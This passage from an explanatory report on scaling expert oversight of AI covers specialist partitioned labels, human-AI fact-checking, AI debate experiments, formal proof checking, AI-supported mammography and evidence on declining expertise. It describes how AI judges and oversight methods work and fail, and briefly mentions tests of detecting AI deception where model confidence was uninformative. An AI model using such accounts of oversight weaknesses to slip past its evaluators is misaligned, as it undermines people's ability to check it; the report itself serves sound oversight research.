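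The judge also reproduces its panel's opinions. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein's finding that experts learn to judge well when they get feedback, but no later event shows whether a news summary was neutral. They acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have set a different standard.

### Dividing a question among specialists

Some questions require more knowledge than any one expert has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only about their own field. Suppose a question lists four possible diagnoses, each from a different branch of medicine. The evaluator picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. If a cardiologist is picked, a yes settles the question, and a no still rules out one option, even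 if the cardiologist doesn't know which of the others is right.

The evaluator can estimate a model's accuracy from the ruled-out options alone:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

A is the accuracy, K is the number of options, and q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option. With four options and q = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

To see why, suppose the model answers 1,000 such questions and chooses the ruled-out option on 100 of them. The evaluator picks the specialists at random, so each of the three wrong options is equally likely to be the one ruled out. About a third of the model's wrong answers will therefore be the ruled-out option, and 100 of those imply about 300 wrong answers in total, or an accuracy of about 70%.

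A ruled-out option carries less information than a full answer. To get an equally precise estimate, the evaluator needs

ruled-out labels = (1 + (K − 2) / A) × ordinary labels

If the model's accuracy is 0.8 and there are four options, matching 100 ordinary labels takes 350 ruled-out options. The number rises steeply with more options or a less accurate model. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, models had to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and were right only about a fifth of the time. With 16 options and an accuracy of 0.2, matching 100 ordinary labels would take 7,100 ruled-out options.

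The method may not save many hours. If a full answer takes each of the four specialists ten minutes, 100 answers take 67 hours, while ruling out 350 options at ten minutes each takes 58 hours. The method is more useful when no available group of experts could give the full answer. Evaluators can also combine the two kinds of label, which reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.96 to 0.73 percentage points in a test on medical abstracts.

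No specialists took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from known answers, so every ruled-out option was wrong. Real specialists would sometimes rule out the correct answer, as a cardiologist would by missing Wellens' pattern and saying "not the heart", and the formula magnifies such mistakes. With four options and a true accuracy of 80%, the estimate would fall to about 76% if specialists made this mistake 2% of the time.

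The formula also requires a fixed list of options. A chatbot's reply to the man with chest pain contains several claims and recommendations, so a cardiologist can't rule it out as a single wrong option. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open questions can be made multiple-choice. For example, when a large software service fails, each team of engineers can say whether the fault lies in its own part.

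### Giving people the uncertain cases

Another approach is to let an AI judge decide the cases it is confident about and give people the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common rating. It was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time on average, or 80.6% when several voted.

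But the people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using their votes for these sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3% and cut the number of mistakes from about 236 with the AI alone to 205. When people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, accuracy rose to 91.3% and mistakes fell to 167.

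People had to rate only 15% of the sentences, but these were harder, and participants completed about 15 ratings an hour on them, compared with about 25 on the full set. The approach would therefore take about a quarter of the hours needed to rate everything.

Participants who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning as well as its evidence followed the AI too readily, and did worse than people without help on the sentences it had got wrong. Participants who saw only the evidence did better than people without help when the AI was right (79.3% correct, compared with 71.3%) and about as well when it was wrong.

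Even this benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool had become much better at the task without help. The evidence no longer made them more accurate on the hard sentences, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Experts might also gain little from such help, since they start with more skill, but the study didn't include any experts.

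Jain also led a broader follow-up, which had much weaker results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini on tests of knowledge, long documents, fact-checking and deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time and the best combination 69.3%, a difference too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

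People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so there was little to gain. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tests, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If an AI judge were equally confident that a stress test was safe for the man with chest pain, his case would never reach a cardiologist.

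Xu and colleagues then tried to help people answer the questions on which the model was least confident. Showing them the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong.

Splitting questions into smaller parts worked for some tasks but not for spotting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues used ordinary people as raters and say that results with experts could be very different.

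Former Google DeepMind researchers have founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that plans to spend its first six months building better judges by combining people and AI. It has an initial grant of $11 million.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. The hope is that the judge will recognise a mistake they couldn't have found alone once the opposing system points it out. In the invented case, one system would defend the stress test and the other would point to the T waves.

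In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 non-experts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words, and a judge could read the whole debate in about three minutes.

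Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. The researchers had deliberately chosen judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge could ask it questions. Accuracy in that group barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

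Pooling several judges' verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not raise accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. An evaluator could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the others to an expert, but about a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

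AI models were less reliable as judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Replacing the human judge with a cheaper model could therefore remove the benefit of the debate.

Debate may also become less useful as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system, debate succeeded most often, but the success rate of every game fell as the system became stronger.

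An error rate of 35% to 42% is far too high for medical advice, so these results don't support using lay judges in place of doctors. Carro and colleagues didn't test experts. A debate might save a cardiologist time by pointing to the right part of an ECG, but it might also mislead one who would otherwise have read it correctly. Testing this would require cases with known answers, and specialists would have to supply most of them.

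### What a proof checker leaves to the expert

A proof checker can replace most of the expert's reading once someone has rewritten the proof in a formal language such as Lean. That rewriting used to be the main obstacle, and *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a blog post from the software-verification company Galois, describes it as slow and error-prone even for experts. The post reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could complete many complex steps but still needed a human "project manager".

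Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, and according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* it took months to verify. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had used Claude to produce a version a computer can check, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026).

A mathematician who trusts the checker doesn't have to follow those 129 pages. They still have to confirm that the computer checked the right statement, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone had mistakenly written that n must be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would qualify, and the checker would accept a trivial proof that didn't establish Fermat's theorem. The mathematician also has to check the definitions and make sure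 the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. This is quick for Fermat's theorem, but a result in a newer field may depend on many definitions that only specialists understand.

Deciding what to prove is harder for software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. In some cases it first fixed bugs it had found. People spent 20 person-years, or about 40,000 hours, verifying the core of the seL4 operating system, but that proof covered much more of what the program does.

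One of Claude's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A security specialist has to decide whether that is enough. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several tasks at once, and software without memory errors can still give wrong results or reveal a password. If a specialist needed four hours to review what each proof covers, reviewing all 123 libraries would take about 490 hours.

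Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can now automate the most difficult and time-consuming parts of software verification. That is plausible for writing proofs, but a developer could still quickly prove the wrong property. Much expert work also has no formal statement to prove. For example, a program could check whether a chatbot's advice follows a guideline's time limit for referring patients, but someone would still have to decide from the ECG and the patient's history which limit applies.

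### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that AI can stretch experts' time in practice comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. For half of the mammograms, two radiologists read each one, as usual. For the other half, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

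According to the medical news site ecancer, interim results showed a 44% cut in reading workload. For a programme that screens 100,000 women, this would reduce the number of readings from 200,000 to 112,000 and, at a minute per reading, save nearly 1,500 hours of radiologists' time. The same number of radiologists could read mammograms for about 1.8 times as many women.

The saving did not lead to more missed cancers. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms.

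Some of the additional cancers may have grown too slowly to ever harm the women. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test of whether the radiologists missed something dangerous. These were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Screening suits both AI support and readers with shorter training because the question hardly changes from one mammogram to the next. Outcomes also become known eventually, whereas a chatbot's developer rarely learns what happened to the patient. But the Swedish researchers had to wait for cancers to appear between screenings before they could report their main result. An evaluator who waited that long to judge a frontier model would probably finish after most users had moved on to a newer one.

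## Whether AI is reducing the supply of future experts

AI could reduce the supply of future experts, even as it helps current experts do more in the same time. People become experts partly by doing routine work that AI can now do. Since 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI, and the number of computing students fell sharply in autumn 2026. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused, and neither change has lasted long enough to leave professions short of experienced people. In medicine, the clearest warning so far is about practising doctors.

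### The missing junior loop

A first-year lawyer who reads hundreds of contracts before a merger is slow and often wrong, and a more senior lawyer has to check the work. After a few years, the beginner can quickly see which clause will cause trouble. If AI reads the contracts instead, the firm saves money at once, but years later too few of its lawyers can tell whether the AI has read a contract correctly. This is the "missing junior loop" that Catalini and colleagues expect. They add that beginners learn which facts matter by watching experts.

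Their equation for the growth of expertise, in simpler symbols, is

dS/dt = δ · E^γ · (M + σP)^(1−γ) − d·S

S is the stock of expertise, and dS/dt is how fast it grows. E is time spent on schooling, M on real work, and P on simulated practice. σ is how realistic that practice is, from 0 to 1, so an hour of practice at σ = 0.5 counts as half an hour of real work. γ is the weight of schooling, which is high in fields like theoretical physics and low in entrepreneurship. People learn at a rate set by δ and lose a share d of their expertise each year.

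Expertise stops changing when the gains equal the losses, and its level is then proportional to E^γ · (M + σP)^(1−γ). Suppose γ is 0.3 and AI takes over 90% of the real work. Expertise eventually falls to 0.1^0.7, or about 20% of its earlier level. If people replace every lost hour with half-realistic practice, M + σP falls only to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and expertise to 0.55^0.7, or about 66%. The loss is smaller in a field that depends more on schooling:

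| | Long-run expertise if γ = 0.3 | Long-run expertise if γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Real work falls by 90%** | 20% | 50% |
| **Half-realistic practice replaces the lost hours** | 66% | 84% |
| **Fully realistic practice replaces the lost hours** | 100% | 100% |

Extra schooling hardly helps when γ is 0.3, because making up for the lost work would take about 215 times as much schooling. Two hours of half-realistic simulated practice would make up for each lost hour of work, but trainees may have to pay for it themselves, whereas employers pay beginners to work.

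The decline would be slow. If people lost 5% of their expertise a year, the stock would be at 89% of its earlier level three years after the work disappeared, 69% after ten years and 49% after twenty.

These values are only illustrations, and the equation assumes that every hour of work is equally instructive. A lawyer probably learns more from the first hundred contracts than from the next nine hundred, so a firm that gave AI only the last nine hundred would remove 90% of the work but much less of the learning. The equation also caps σ at 1, so an hour of simulation can never teach more than an hour of real work, but Catalini and colleagues write that AI could create simulations far more efficient than learning on the job. If they are right, the equation underestimates how much simulation can teach.

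### The codifier's curse

Experts may also speed up their own replacement, which is the "codifier's curse". Catalini and colleagues represent it with a term for the knowledge that machines gain from experts:

knowledge captured = β × hours of expert judgement

β measures how much of an expert's work digital systems record. It is high when a hospital logs every correction that a cardiologist makes to a chatbot's advice, and close to zero when the cardiologist advises a colleague in the corridor. Experts earn their pay largely by handling unusual cases. Once the chatbot's developer has trained it on enough corrected ECGs with Wellens' pattern, that case is no longer unusual.

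Refusing to take part does little good if others accept. Suppose a developer offers 100 cardiologists $10,000 each to grade answers, and the resulting model would cost every cardiologist $50,000 in future income. If all 100 refuse, nobody loses anything. But if 99 accept, the one who refuses still loses the $50,000 and doesn't get the $10,000. Each cardiologist therefore has a reason to accept, but if they all do, each ends up $40,000 worse off. The Star similarly describes Mercor's contractors as people paid to help make their own jobs obsolete.

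The curse does not necessarily leave oversight short of experts. If a model really learns to recognise Wellens' pattern, developers need fewer cardiologists to check for it. The danger is that a model becomes good enough for employers to stop hiring beginners but still needs experts to check it. Students may also avoid a profession because they wrongly expect AI to take it over.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

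The most detailed evidence on beginners comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its monthly payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

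Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people in exposed occupations but did not dismiss more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. These patterns fit the missing junior loop. If AI caused the whole 19% shortfall, and real work fell permanently by the same share, long-run expertise in those occupations would be about 14% lower under the equation with γ at 0.3.

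Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. One difficulty is that the exposed occupations employ more graduates. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but only by about 9 after the economists adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. The larger figure is a better estimate of AI's effect if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, while the smaller one is better if something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates.

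The occupations most exposed to AI gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic boom and had occurred by November 2022. The other 17 points came later and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

Other economists have suggested that higher interest rates or remote work explain the drop in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain this drop well. In the payroll data, allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimated link with AI. Allowing for remote work changed it only a little, but Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the link.

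National surveys show a weaker effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 percentage points in ADP's payroll data and a statistically insignificant 2.2 points in a large government survey. ADP's sample has a higher share of large firms and AI-exposed jobs than the economy as a whole.

Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. Compared with older graduates and with young people without degrees, recent graduates did no worse than in earlier summers. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. Wu is also one of the three economists behind the missing junior loop. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October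 analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear effect of AI on employment.

These results contradict the payroll data less than they seem to. The supply of expert evaluators depends more on which occupations people enter than on how many are unemployed. A graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a warehouse is employed but isn't learning to judge software.

Many of the jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service, don't lead to the kind of expertise that oversight needs. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, but the difference between more and less exposed occupations was much smaller. The evidence that AI is responsible is therefore weaker in the occupations most like the professions that supply expert evaluators.

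### Junior lawyers and trainee doctors

The 19% figure is a poor guide to the hiring of junior lawyers. Americans rarely finish law school before they are 25, so the youngest group in the payroll data contains few lawyers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also classify lawyers as having relatively low exposure to AI, because their work involves so much contact with people. That classification may understate how much AI can help junior lawyers, who do more reading and drafting than partners.

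Hiring figures alone might not reveal the problem in law either. If a firm keeps hiring 50 graduates a year but gives the contract work to AI, its headcount stays the same while its beginners get less practice. A better test would combine the number of beginners per partner with the hours they spend reading and drafting themselves.

Medicine has some protection because the number of American residency places depends on hospital budgets and public money, so a program that reads scans does not by itself remove a place. But trainees can still get less practice. Suppose a breast-screening clinic keeps all its trainees after AI cuts the reading workload by 44%, as it did in the Swedish trial. If the trainees' readings fall by the same proportion, they get 56% of their former practice, and under the equation with γ at 0.3, their long-run expertise in this task falls to 67% of its former level.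 The clinic could avoid this by screening more women or by having trainees read some mammograms that the program has already cleared.

The number of new doctors can't yet show how students are reacting to AI, because most Americans who graduated from medical school in 2026 entered it in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Enrolment in health subjects is a better early sign. In autumn 2026 it rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges, 4.3% at two-year colleges and 2.0% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). These figures don't directly measure how many students will become doctors, because they include nursing and other health professions, and many future doctors study something else first.

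### The fall in computing enrolment

In the same data, by contrast, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Total enrolment hardly changed.

A 12.4% fall in one year can mean a much larger fall in the number of new students. Suppose a department has four year groups of 25 students, and nobody drops out or changes subject. If the total falls from 100 to about 88 when one group graduates and another arrives, the new group must have about 13 students, about half as many as the group it replaces. In practice, some of the fall comes from students switching subjects. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 final-year students in computer science and 34 in the year below, according to MarketWatch (2026).

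The fall in computer science enrollment follows a long boom. MarketWatch reports that the University of Tennessee in Knoxville had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 in 2025. Even after the 17% drop in the last year, the department was nearly twice its 2015 size. Some of the students who stayed away may have been more interested in the salaries than in the subject, in which case the field would lose fewer future experts than students.

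AI is one of several likely causes of the fall in enrolment. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) names uncertainty about AI in technology fields alongside the cost of college and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. The loan limits may help explain why enrolment in master's degrees fell by 3.7% across all subjects, but they don't apply to undergraduates, so worries about jobs probably account for more of the fall in undergraduate computing enrolment.

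For AI oversight, the loss matters most in computer security and AI model evaluation, though both fields also take people without a computing degree. Enrolment in doctoral programmes, which train many researchers, fell by only 0.5% across all subjects.

### Doctors who get used to AI

AI may also weaken the skills of people who are already experts. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

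The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it.

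But the comparison was not randomised, and more than the AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, nearly twice as many as before, so the doctors may have been more rushed or the patients different. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The AI could have failed to make up for the doctors' lost attention, or something unrelated to skill could have lowered detection both with and without the AI. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

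*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this study. A Norwegian trial on a similar question had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory test.

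| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors (6)** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Less experienced doctors (7)** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used the AI. After it was removed, neither they nor the more experienced doctors had a detection rate significantly different from their starting rate. Of the 13 doctors, six ended with a lower rate than they started with, five with a higher one and two with about the same.

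The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may reverse after doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss.

The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out harm. Among experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase about a year and a half after the first, by which time they might have improved anyway, and some of them did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in that phase.

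The Polish result is the more relevant warning for oversight, because many expert evaluators will use AI in their ordinary work and then have to judge AI output without its help. An organiser could easily guard against a loss of skill by testing evaluators without AI, on cases with known answers, before each project. If the loss is temporary, practice or a few weeks without AI might restore the skill.

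### AI as a source of practice

AI can also help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, those who had used AI during their first training later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. With so few people, one unusually able trainee could explain the difference. The less experienced doctors' improvement in the Norwegian trial did not clearly persist without the AI, which suggests a more modest benefit. AI that marks a growth helps a doctor find that growth, but the doctor may learn more by searching first and then seeing the AI's answer.

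Catalini and colleagues are more hopeful about simulation. An AI system could play a patient whose chest pain has gone, show an ECG and let a trainee choose the next test. A trainee might see Wellens' pattern 50 times a month this way, compared with only a few times a year on a ward. These extra cases raise P in the equation, and better simulations raise σ. A simulated patient is realistic only if its creators know how real patients behave, so experienced cardiologists would have to check the cases.

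Evaluating AI output is another possible form of practice, and it is paid work. Working as fast as the lawyers who scored AI-written drafts for Yang and colleagues, a junior lawyer could grade 100 drafts in a day and then compare the grades with an expert panel's. People can improve quickly at this kind of work, as the pool of participants in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment did.

But evaluation is only part of a professional's work. A junior lawyer who grades drafts doesn't have to find out what a client wants or deal with the consequences of bad advice. Developers also prefer to hire people who are already experts. Even if Mercor gave all its paid hours to beginners, those hours would provide full-time work for only about a tenth of the people who finish an American residency or law degree each year. And each hour of grading gives developers more data with which to automate the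 work, so training beginners this way adds to the codifier's curse.

### When a shortage would appear

Employment and enrolment respond to AI within months, while the number of experienced people changes over many years. The dates below are based on the assumption that people who are not hired or enrolled don't enter the field later by another route.

| Change | What is visible by late 2026 | When it would affect the number of experts |
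|---|---|---|
| **Less hiring of young people in exposed occupations** | A 19% shortfall, with disputed causes | From about 2033 for people with ten years' experience |
| **Fewer computing students** | A fall of 10% to 12% in one year | From about 2030 for graduates, and 2035 for those with five years' experience |
| **Fewer students who aim to become doctors** | No sign of this in health enrolment, which is growing | From about 2040 for cardiologists, if numbers fell now |
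| **Less skill without AI among practising doctors** | A fall in one study, and no lasting change in another | Within months, though the loss may be temporary |

A temporary drop in hiring can leave a gap that lasts much longer. Suppose a profession hires 19% fewer beginners each year from 2023 to 2029 and then returns to normal. If careers last 35 years, the profession ends up only about 4% smaller. But in 2035 it would have 19% fewer people with six to twelve years' experience, and higher pay could not quickly produce more of them. Senior colleagues could do much of their evaluation work, since long experience adds little to a professional's accuracy. Replacing them would be harder in a specialty with only a few dozen members, where a 19% shortfall might leave nobody with that much experience free to help.
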